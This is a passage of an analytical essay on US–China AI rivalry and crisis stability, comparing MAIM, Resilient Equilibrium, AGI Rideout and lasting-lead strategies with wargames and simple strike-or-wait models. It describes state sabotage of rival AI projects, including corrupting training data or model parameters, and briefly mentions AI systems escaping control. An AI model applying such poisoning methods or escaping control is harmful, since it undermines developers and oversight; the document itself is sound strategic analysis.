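A pledge on nuclear command systems would protect one kind of target, but a government also needs a policy for the period in which it or its rival may pull ahead. Most strategists who have written about that period look beyond flaw-finding models and worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of work and can improve itself with little human help, while superintelligence would far outdo people at nearly all mental tasks. A lead of a few months in either could matter much more than Anthropic's lead in April 2026, because the leader might use its AI to build still better AI and stay ahead for good.

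### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the claim that no great power would let another reach superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a rival that controlled such a system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone, so other states would act in either case. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

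They most fear a project in which AI systems do all the AI research. Their example is a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of advances would take a year, and a rival would have little time to respond.

A rival's spies would first find out what such a project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or the model's parameters so that the finished system performed worse than its makers expected, as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station, and as a last resort it could bomb the site or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing will probably be unnecessary and that the owner could not stop all of these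 attacks. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

They therefore think the great powers are already in a state of MAIM, but that it needs upkeep. Governments would tell each other how they rank different kinds of attack, so that nobody mistakes a hacked training run for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, develop more ways to disable a project by hacking, and stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to reckless regimes. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. The two sides would also agree not to fortify their data centres, following the precedent of the ABM Treaty, which kept each superpower exposed to the other's missiles.

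They reject a voluntary halt to dangerous AI work because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify it. They see the standoff as a temporary period in which fear of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections.

### Doubts about the threat

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the threat of sabotage is not credible. AI depends on hundreds of sites, and he argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against bombing than against quiet sabotage, since a single insider might ruin a training run.

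Quiet sabotage is also a poor deterrent because the victim may not notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training runs are hard to predict, which makes sabotage easier to hide. For the same reason, a laboratory whose new model disappoints may wrongly suspect a foreign attack, and its government may retaliate.

It is also unclear when a state should carry out the threat. If superintelligence arrives in a thousand small steps, as Mazarr expects, a rival will have no clear moment to attack. If it waits too long, the leader's AI may already be able to block the attack, so it has a reason to attack early and on poor evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* found that mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome in a simple model of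 the race. That supports the prediction that states would sabotage each other, but not the hope that fear of sabotage would deter them from racing.

Mazarr adds that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM has each side permanently ready to attack first. The superpowers left their cities exposed and protected the missiles and submarines they would use to retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat an AI project like a city, which has to stay exposed, while Mazarr treats it more like a submarine, which has to survive. The history does not show which comparison is right, because the same data centre can serve hospitals one month and train a military model the next.

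### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, such as terrorists who design a pathogen, criminals who hack a power grid or AI systems that escape control. Few of these would come from a great power, and none would give one country lasting dominance. He also argues that advances will be uneven, because scientists have to validate discoveries and manufacturers have to build products before a lead in AI becomes a lead in power. The events of 2026 fit this picture so far, since Anthropic's lead was brief and confined to one skill. But Mythos Preview fell far short of a system that does all its developer's research, so it is weak evidence about what such a system would do.

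He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would make this its official doctrine and refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. The two countries could coordinate on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also learn as much as it could about Chinese AI, build a system for reporting accidents and misuse, and keep investing so that it never fell far behind.

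Mazarr's strategy centres on resilience. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure and to add spare capacity, so that nobody could gain from a surprise attack on it. He would also make the rest of society more resilient through much stronger cyber security, better protection for essential services, public training, and practice at working when systems fail.

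The promise would cover far more than a pledge on nuclear command, including commercial data centres, and would be just as hard to verify. Mazarr concedes that promises alone are not enough when the two countries trust each other so little. Even a promise backed by inspections may not last until the end of the race. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* concludes that the threat of punishing a cheat weakens as AGI seems closer, because less time is left to carry it out.

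Some of Mazarr's measures also conflict. He wants Washington to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If Beijing did the same, each side would know less about the other and have more reason to fear a hidden breakthrough. Spare capacity and stronger walls don't have this drawback, since a rival can still see and count well-protected data centres.

### Riding out the transition

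Two other RAND researchers, the former nuclear analyst David Frelinger and the political scientist Karl Mueller, propose a similar policy that depends less on Chinese promises. They call it AGI Rideout, after the idea in nuclear strategy that a country able to ride out an attack does not have to respond at once. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the period they have in mind to the years between the 1950s, when the superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when their arsenals could survive one and crises became less intense.

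Mueller also likens AI development to shooting the rapids, where much of the task is to survive. Governments can't do much about the speed of the current or see far ahead. Frelinger adds that nobody has mapped this river, so a route that looks safe may hide a problem further on. He sees time as an asset because leaders who have it can make a mistake without losing everything.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) mainly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would not disrupt its progress, and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival gets from AI. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

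The first of these measures suits a short-lived advantage well, because a state that expects to survive whatever its rival does with a brief lead has less reason to attack before the lead grows. Countering the rival's new forces without alarming it is harder. A system that stops drones on a battlefield doesn't threaten a nuclear deterrent, but one that stops AI-guided missiles might also stop nuclear retaliation, as the Soviets feared Reagan's shield would. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy could therefore calm a crisis or worsen it, depending on which defences Washington builds.

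There is also an economic argument for putting up with a rival's lead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, points out that AI brings losses from accidents and misuse as well as gains, and that a country which manages the losses better can overtake one that started earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader gains 10 units a year and loses 4, while a rival starts two years later, gains 10 and loses 2. After n years the leader has 6n and the rival has 8(n − 2). The two are equal when

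6n = 8(n − 2), so n = 8

and from the ninth year the rival is ahead. A government that believed this would have little reason to bomb a data centre in the first year. But the calculation only holds if the leader cannot use its early years to disarm or coerce the rival, so the rival still needs secure networks and a second-strike capability.

### The case for a lasting lead

Some influential people in AI think that shared safety is the wrong aim. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the dominance the United States gained when the Soviet Union collapsed would last. He also proposed offering the benefits of AI to countries that supported the coalition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former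 OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. Also in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Its supporters think a race is inevitable and the winner will set the terms, so an agreement to share safety would leave democracies at the mercy of whichever government cheated. They argue that a large, lasting lead would discourage a rival from attacking because it could not hope to gain, whereas a lead of a few months encourages attack. They therefore think the best protection against the dangers of a short-lived lead is to make it last. Anthropic's call for a "decisive lead" at Glasswing's launch reflects similar thinking.

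Political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has and either may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. Frelinger and Mueller worry about the same misunderstandings but want to give leaders more time to resolve them. Kreps's remedy works only if AGI's arrival ends the uncertainty, and it may not be clear when AGI has arrived.

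Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of those who want a lasting lead, but argue that it gives rivals a reason to attack. If the first superintelligence would cancel every other country's nuclear deterrent, a rational rival would attack before it was finished. The leader would be safe only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could still win the race. But supporters of the race assume that governments understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. The third condition requires a close race, in which nobody has a commanding lead. A rival might therefore judge a limited strike on data centres and chip factories less dangerous than permanent inferiority.

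A lasting lead therefore has to start small, and the leader is most vulnerable while the lead is growing. This argument is weaker if military advantage builds up gradually, since a rival would see no obvious moment to attack. But then the rival could probably keep up, and the lead would protect the leader less than its supporters hope.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, arguing that if the first to build AGI wins everything, each government would rather release a system it knows to be unsafe than let its rival go first. The essay calls this the "suicide region" and concludes that deterrence stops working there. That would weaken MAIM too, because a government that sees defeat as the end of the state may keep developing AGI despite the threat of sabotage.

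### Where hardening meets sabotage

The strategies part company most clearly over whether a country's AI projects should be easy to attack.

| Strategy | Protection for a country's own AI projects | Response to a rival's lead |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Both sides leave large data centres unfortified | Sabotage a project that aims at dominance |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Harden, disperse and conceal them | Tolerate it, and stay close behind |
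| AGI Rideout | Make the whole industry resilient | Survive it, and counter the forces it produces |
| Lasting lead | Protect them, since an attack could end the lead | Prevent it by moving faster |

When programmes that give defenders early access lead to successful repairs, they weaken any deterrent that depends on hacking, although nobody designed them to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a zero-day in Slack, an office messaging service, or in the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Apple is a Glasswing partner, and whenever it fixes such a flaw, a foreign agency may lose a way in. OpenAI's help for utilities likewise makes it harder to cut the power to a data centre.

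It also weakens the deterrent unevenly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it. But the country with the best AI for hacking can protect its own projects best and attack its rival's most easily. During a temporary American lead, China would have the strongest motive for sabotage but the weakest tools. It could still use insiders or access its hackers had gained earlier, as in Volt Typhoon. If those failed, it would be left with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once projects can resist hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone, which it calls dangerously unstable.

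MAIM has a version of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to patch their systems and guard against disloyal staff so that terrorists cannot steal a powerful model, but the same precautions also hinder sabotage by foreign governments. Their strategy needs laboratories that can keep out terrorists but not states, and that gap will narrow as AI gives small companies better defences.

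States can harden some systems without weakening the threat of sabotage. Hospitals that keep working through a cyber attack, and nuclear forces that can still receive their orders, limit what the leader in AI can do with its advantage without protecting its training runs from sabotage. States could strengthen these systems and still leave their largest AI projects open to inspection. The power grid is a harder case because it supplies hospitals, nuclear forces and AI projects alike, so a government that found an intruder there could not tell whether the target was a data centre or a command post.

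Inspection is one way to protect an AI project without hiding its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day read a facility's code on site and report only whether it was building a forbidden system. Governments could prepare for this at home. RAND's study of restraint points out that a state cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping a promise if it cannot see what its own AI companies are doing. The study recommends registers of computing power, audits of data centres and compulsory incident reports, and suggests helping a rival that finds such oversight too costly.

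In a window of a few months, a state can begin protecting essential services without persuading its rival of anything, which is a large advantage over the other approaches. Protection also does some good whether AGI arrives suddenly, slowly or never. Its weakness is the patch gap, since much of the work would be unfinished when the window closed. A laggard could threaten sabotage sooner, but it would do so when its tools and information were at their worst.

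### What the games can show

Researchers use games to study these strategies because they can't test them on real governments. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game built to study when the United States or China might use cyber attacks or military force to slow the other's AI development. The game was also meant to explore how beliefs about the speed of AI affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the findings from early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses", and an exploratory game can't support firmer conclusions.

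Other exercises suggest that players' beliefs do affect how aggressively they act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally.

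These results fit both Mazarr's fear of misperception and the claim of MAIM's supporters that states would not remain passive. The results can't establish that the belief caused the aggression, because people who already favour a hard line may also be quicker to believe that the first to reach AGI wins everything.

Small numbers are a further problem. Imagine a crisis that would lead to an attack one time in four. Ten groups could play it and all keep the peace with probability

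0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

or about one chance in eighteen, so even ten quiet games would not show that the crisis was safe. A game that ended in war would show only that somebody could find a path to war. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the case for analytic wargames, which researchers design like experiments, with controlled variables and many repetitions. For AI rivalry, researchers could tell half the groups, chosen at random, that a lead will last and the other half that it will fade within months, then compare how often each half attacks. A second version could vary whether the players' data centres are hardened, which is the point on which Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM make opposite predictions.

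## How the measures change the incentive to strike first

Wargames such as Breakwater show how people behave in an imagined crisis, but it is hard to tell afterwards which part of a policy made the difference. The short calculation below is much cruder, but its parts are easier to examine separately. It expresses early access for defenders, shared defences and pledges on nuclear command in the same few quantities. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The calculation can show whether a measure raises or lowers the incentive to strike first, and why, but not how likely any real government is to attack.

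### Strike or wait

Suppose a state in a crisis has only two choices. If it strikes first, it disables the other side's retaliation with probability q and gains G. If the strike fails to do that, retaliation costs it C. Striking is then worth

qG − (1 − q)C

If the state waits, the other side may strike first. The chance of that is r and the damage would be D, so waiting is worth

−rD

In the starting case, q is 0.6, G is 40, C is 100, r is 0.1 and D is 120. D is larger than C because a state that is struck first faces an undamaged enemy. Striking is worth 24 − 40 = −16 and waiting is worth −12. Waiting is the smaller loss, so the state holds back.

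Waiting is the better choice by only a thin margin. If the state's estimate of r rises from 10 per cent to just over 13, striking becomes better, even though nobody's weapons have changed. At 20 per cent, waiting is worth −24. A state with a short AI lead could raise its estimate to 20 per cent by looking ahead. It may see little danger of attack today, but it expects its rival to have an equal model within months, and it includes that later danger in its estimate.

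The table gives this case and six others. G is 40 throughout, and the last two rows take the rival's point of view.

| Case | q | C | r | D | Striking | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.6 | 100 | 0.1 | 120 | −16 | −12 | Wait |
| More fear of attack | 0.6 | 100 | 0.2 | 120 | −16 | −24 | Strike |
| Only its own side protected | 0.6 | 50 | 0.1 | 60 | +4 | −6 | Strike |
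| Both sides protected | 0.2 | 50 | 0.05 | 60 | −32 | −3 | Wait |
| It keeps a pledge to leave NC3 alone | 0.4 | 100 | 0.1 | 120 | −44 | −12 | Wait |
| Rival, while the other side hardens | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 120 | −30 | −48 | Strike |
| Rival, after the other side has hardened | 0.2 | 100 | 0.4 | 120 | −72 | −48 | Wait |

### What each measure does to the sums

The third row shows a problem for any programme that protects only one country. Halving the damage an attack can do makes the state safer whether it strikes or waits, but it raises the value of striking more. Each one-point reduction in C adds 0.4 to the value of striking, while each one-point reduction in D adds only 0.1 to the value of waiting, because these are the probabilities of retaliation and of an unprovoked attack. Better protection therefore increases the incentive to strike as long as retaliation after a strike is more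 likely than an unprovoked attack.

For software repairs, this danger is smaller than the row suggests. In the base case, protection has to cut the damage by more than a seventh before the state decides to strike first. Fixing browsers and water-company networks could cut it that much in a purely digital conflict, but would do almost nothing against warheads. The closest real-world match to the row is a missile shield, and Soviet leaders feared Reagan's proposed shield because it could make a first strike more attractive.

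Some repairs make a state safer without giving it more reason to strike first. When a state secures its own warning systems and its links to its missiles, its rival has less chance of disarming it and so less reason to strike, which lowers r. The state's own chance of disarming the rival stays the same, as does the damage it would suffer from retaliation. Of everything a government can do alone, this is the best thing to do first, but defender-first programmes have so far concentrated on other software.

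Shared protection looks very stable in the table almost entirely because q falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If both societies were protected and q stayed at 0.6, striking would be worth +4 and waiting −3, so the state would attack. If q fell to 0.2 and neither society were protected, striking would be worth −72 and waiting −6. By itself, protecting the societies makes the arrangement more fragile. The state would strike once q rose above about 0.52, instead of about 0.67 without protection, so a newly discovered flaw in the rival's systems matters more. Glaser makes a similar argument about good missile defences.

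The effect on crisis stability therefore depends heavily on what the leader shares. American help in securing Chinese warning systems would change q far more than help in securing Chinese hospitals, which would be worth giving for its own sake but would barely affect q. However, Beijing would be most reluctant to accept help with its warning systems.

A pledge to stay out of nuclear command systems also lowers q, though only to 0.4 in the table, because missiles and bombers could still destroy some of the rival's forces. Even so, the state would now hold back until it put the chance of attack above 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent before.

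These changes all occur on the side that makes the promise. The rival cannot see whether that side has stayed out of its networks, so its estimate of r may hardly change. If the rival starts from the base case and already puts r at 20 per cent, it would strike even a state that had kept its promise.

### The months before the work is finished

Hardening takes time, and a rival that sees it under way may suspect that the state is preparing to strike. In the sixth row, the rival trails in AI and puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent, partly for this reason. It can still disable the other side's retaliation half the time. Striking is worth −30 and waiting −48, so it does better by striking. Once the hardening is complete, striking is worth −72 and the rival waits, though it is just as afraid of an attack. Because it will lose the option of striking first, it may strike before the work is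 finished.

How long the temptation lasts depends on the order of the work. With these numbers it ends when q falls below about 0.37, well before the work is finished. Suppose the engineers reduce q from 0.5 to 0.2 at an even pace over ten months. The rival is then tempted for a little over four months. If they start with the links that matter most and achieve half the reduction in two months, the temptation ends in under two months. A government short of time should therefore begin with the few systems on which retaliation depends, even if others are easier to fix.

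The other remedy is to lower the rival's fear before the work starts. If its estimate of r were below 25 per cent instead of 40, it would hold back throughout. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make preventive war less likely, makes a similar point about more advanced AI. The rival does not have to be certain that nobody will overrun it, because somewhat more confidence may be enough to keep it from seeing war as the better option.

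A rival cannot panic about repairs it does not know of, but it will decide whether to attack using the q it believes in. If q has fallen to 0.2 and the rival still assumes 0.5, it may attack expecting a payoff of −30 when the true expected payoff is −72, and the other side suffers an attack that the repairs could have deterred. Once hardening is finished, it does most good if the rival knows about it. Keeping it secret until then is safer, but if it is discovered halfway through, the secrecy will look like preparation for war.

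### What the two formulas leave out

The calculation treats r as a fixed number, although the rival is making the same calculation. If each side knows that the other has passed its limit, r jumps towards 1 for both, as in Schelling's first model. The calculation also values waiting at zero at most, because it leaves out the benefits of peace, which for most governments include trade, survival and staying in office. Including those benefits would make every state in the table more willing to wait.

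It leaves out the revulsion that leaders may feel at killing millions of people, the role of allies, and the chance that one strike leads to a long war. It treats retaliation as all or nothing, whereas a real attack might destroy most of an arsenal and leave a few weapons. It also gives a state only two choices, when a real state could raise its alert level, attack something less important or negotiate. Leaving out negotiation is the most serious omission, because two states that both expect to lose from a war have an obvious reason to make a deal.

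### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that a deal both sides prefer to war nearly always exists. War destroys things, so both would do better to divide what they are fighting over in line with their chances of winning. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to do so.

One of Fearon's answers is that each side has reason to hide some of what it knows about its own strength. In 1904 Russia thought it could almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at even, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and would have preferred a compromise. But Fearon notes that the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A state with an AI lead in exploitation has the same problem because, as Gartzke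 and Lindsay pointed out, a state that reveals its way into a rival's networks is likely to lose that access.

Fearon's paper also gives a reason to discount promises that involve no sacrifice or risk. If a state could announce any position on those terms, it would announce whatever got it the best treatment, so the other side would learn nothing. Fearon was writing about threats to fight, but the argument also applies to pledges of restraint. A rival learns more from a government that spends money on separating its nuclear networks from its conventional ones, or gives up a useful base, than from one that issues a statement.

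Fearon's other answer is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the larger danger in a race to superintelligence. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when this problem leads to war. Suppose one side is strong now but expects to weaken. To keep the peace, the other side has to offer it at least what it could get by fighting. Part of that offer is a promise about the future, when the other side will be stronger and able to break its word. If the shift in power is larger than what the two save by not fighting, no believable offer is big enough.

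For patient states Powell's condition for war reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of it, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

Between nuclear powers this is reassuring. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of whatever was at stake, so on this formula no change in relative power, however fast, makes it worth starting. But Powell assumes that war does the same damage whoever wins. If leaders came to think that AI would let them disarm a rival and escape retaliation, their own d would be small, and the formula would no longer rule out an attack. His result therefore depends on the same quantity as the table.

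He also showed that the incentive to strike first and the fear of decline are the same problem. A state that holds back in a crisis gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice as striking first or letting the other side do so. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 37 to 63 per cent, and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the advantage is just large enough to rule out any stable deal.

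The same account applies to the rival of a state that is hardening its systems. As the table's last two rows show, each command link the state repairs reduces what the rival could gain by fighting. The state could offer a pledge, inspections or a share of its fixes in return, but the rival has to believe that the offer will last once the state no longer fears the rival. An early offer that the state cannot easily take back is therefore worth more to the rival than a better one due after the repairs are finished. Fixes that the rival has already installed are hard to take back, whereas access to a model on somebody else's servers can be withdrawn.

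Powell's work also complicates the advice to hurry. He examines a later model by Fearon, in which two states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. Fearon found that the states never fight if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, because the stronger side can keep adjusting its demands. They fight when one concession makes the odds jump. Powell replied that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize, only a fairly large jump guarantees a fight.

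On this view a state should share fixes and harden its systems in small steps, offering the rival something at each step. The table suggests finishing the vital part quickly. The two recommendations conflict only if the rival is likely to notice the work and has time to act. A weekend's repair gives the rival no time to act, but a repair that takes a year, as most work on nuclear command systems does, should include compensation for the rival along the way.

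More information does not always make war less likely. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. A rival that learned through inspections how far behind it was might become more dangerous than one that could still hope the gap was small. Transparency calms a state when the truth is less alarming than its suspicions, which may not be the case during a real AI lead.

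In Powell's last mechanism, a state that must keep paying indefinitely to deter an attack may come to see fighting once to remove the threat as cheaper. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the expense of permanent readiness might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Defence against AI-driven intrusion is a similar recurring expense, because each new model may find flaws that the last one missed. In the base case, striking becomes the better choice if constant repairs cost more than 4 units. Cheap, automatic patching would reduce that pressure, which is a benefit of defender-first programmes that a count of flaws does not capture.

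### Root's race to sabotage

Philip Root's 2026 paper for RAND starts instead from the race for artificial general intelligence. Root first models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this model, the players are the United States and China, and the betrayal is sabotage. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each has reason to sabotage the other.

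Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the rivalry less stable: "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. The effect of repetition is the most surprising, because repeated play often sustains cooperation in games of this kind by letting players punish a cheat in the next round. The earlier calculation about mutual defence relied on this reasoning, which assumes a next round on roughly equal terms. If the winner of one round can cripple the loser, the threat of later punishment does little to deter cheating.

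His players seem much more aggressive than the base-case state in the table, which waits. This is partly because sabotage is a smaller step than a disarming strike. Suppose sabotage brings half the gain, 20, and retaliation would mean a loss of only 20, with the same 0.6 chance of no retaliation. Sabotage is then worth 12 − 8 = +4, compared with −12 for waiting. A state that would never launch a first strike might therefore readily corrupt a rival's training run. The calculation for striking first is a poor guide to lesser attacks, which may be the more likely way for a crisis to begin.

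Root's final version adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, AI that doesn't do what its makers intended and the spread of dangerous models. Cooperation to stop that spread can then become worthwhile. This result supports measures against third parties more than measures between the two rivals. Washington and Beijing might, for example, agree to keep an exploit-building model away from criminals while each kept using its own against the other.

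### Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear power?

The base case gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of disabling retaliation, and a great deal hangs on that figure. A first-strike formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much. Leaving out a fixed cost, and using the symbols above, a strike breaks even when the gain is

G = (1 − q)C ÷ q

With C at 100, the gain must reach about 67 to justify the attempt if q is 0.6, 400 if q is 0.2, and 1,900 if q is 0.05. At low values of q, hardly any gain would be large enough.

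Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that q could become high. He says an attacker must simultaneously stop the victim launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He argues that cost has been a bigger obstacle to this than physics.

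AI could lower the cost of missile defence, because much of the cost of building rockets and satellites is engineering, testing and paperwork. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A defender who spends $10 million on an interceptor for every $1 million missile goes broke, but an attacker could afford a shield if interceptors cost $100,000 each. Constellations of radar and laser satellites could look for the traces that submarines leave, and underwater drones could follow the submarines they found. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which he thinks would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

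Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment disagree. In 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), they accept that AI will help to sort sensor data and track launchers. But they argue that submarines are hard to find because the ocean is huge and seawater blocks most signals. A country that fears for its launchers can put nets over roads, build decoys, drive at night or, in a crisis, blind the attacker's satellites. Most of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI.

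Winter-Levy and Lalwani's strongest argument is that a president could not be certain a disarming strike would work. Nobody can rehearse one on the real target, so the president would have to launch hundreds of warheads relying on a system that had never been used for this. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal would still fail, because a country with 600 warheads would have 30 left, and one missed submarine might carry up to 200. They also point out that the United States once had the only nuclear weapons in the world and did not use that advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon reaches the same conclusion about AGI, provided that rivals take care with their forces.

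The arithmetic of a combined attack favours the sceptics. If an attacker has five separate military tasks and a 90 per cent chance at each, it succeeds at all of them with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The base case therefore assumes an attacker that is already very good at every task. The tasks are not really independent. Strong missile defences could make up for a missed launcher, but one unexpected countermeasure could also make several tasks fail at once.

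Time matters even more than skill, because a transient window lasts months and Pimpale's satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build. He is writing about the next decade. Within a few months, a new model could supply only the digital part of his programme, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright. A model like Mythos might instead confuse or delay them, or make their operators doubt them.

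Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that cyber attack is the most plausible way to paralyse a nuclear response, because the networks that connect leaders to weapons are more exposed than bunkers hundreds of metres underground. An intruder might only have to delay retaliation until missiles had destroyed the launchers. They think usable flaws probably exist, but testing an exploit on a nuclear network could start a war, and some countries have arrangements for retaliating after losing contact with their leaders. They recorded the interview in November 2025, several months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so their view of the digital danger may be a little out of date, though the problem of testing remains.

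For a short lead over a major nuclear power, about 0.05 seems a better guess for q than 0.6, though nobody outside governments can check it. Striking first is then worth −93, and a state would prefer to do so only if it put the chance of being attacked above 77 per cent. q should be higher against a country with few launchers, no submarines and old command systems. It could also rise if AI improved faster than threatened states adapted, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede.

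A low q does not remove the danger if a state expects to lose everything by waiting. With the numbers above, a government that put the chance of attack above about 83 per cent would strike even with no hope of avoiding retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes an AGI race in similar terms and, like the Lowy Institute's essay, assumes that the winner takes everything. That assumption is far-fetched for an advantage in finding software flaws, but a government might still believe it, particularly if its advisers expected one breakthrough to lead quickly to the next.

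### Confidence on both sides

A government acts on its estimate of q, which can be too high or too low. Suppose a leader is told that a new tool gives a 70 per cent chance of disabling retaliation, when the true chance is 40 per cent. Striking appears to be worth −2 and waiting −12, so the leader attacks, but the strike is really worth −44. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks such errors are likely soon after a technology appears, when expectations run ahead of performance and users stop looking for mistakes. Later, people can come to distrust a system that has become reliable.

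The laggard can make the opposite error and assume that its rival's tool works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that fears of a first strike could make states quicker to strike even if those fears were unjustified. Pimpale expects worried governments to react before any of the hardware arrives, by building more warheads, shortening the time for decisions and relying on launch-on-warning. Each of those steps would raise r for the other side, which could then cite the step as proof of hostile intent.

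Horowitz adds another way secure forces lower r. He argues that the more confident a state is that its weapons would survive an attack, the less likely it is to give AI dangerous jobs in its nuclear systems. A state that doubts it could retaliate has reason to want faster warning and automatic responses. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the general staff did not answer.

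Fast automated warning systems are dangerous because they make mistakes that people sometimes catch. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. That system did not use machine learning. One that did would have to train on simulated attacks, since there are no real ones, and a hacker might be able to deceive it. An officer who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm as Petrov did.

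Horowitz admits that there is still little evidence on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems, so his link between confidence and caution is a prediction. If he is right, breaking into a rival's command network carries a risk that the attacker's planners could easily miss. Even if the intruder changes nothing, a rival that discovers the intrusion has a reason to take people out of its launch decisions, and a launch set off by a false alarm would then hit the intruder's own country.
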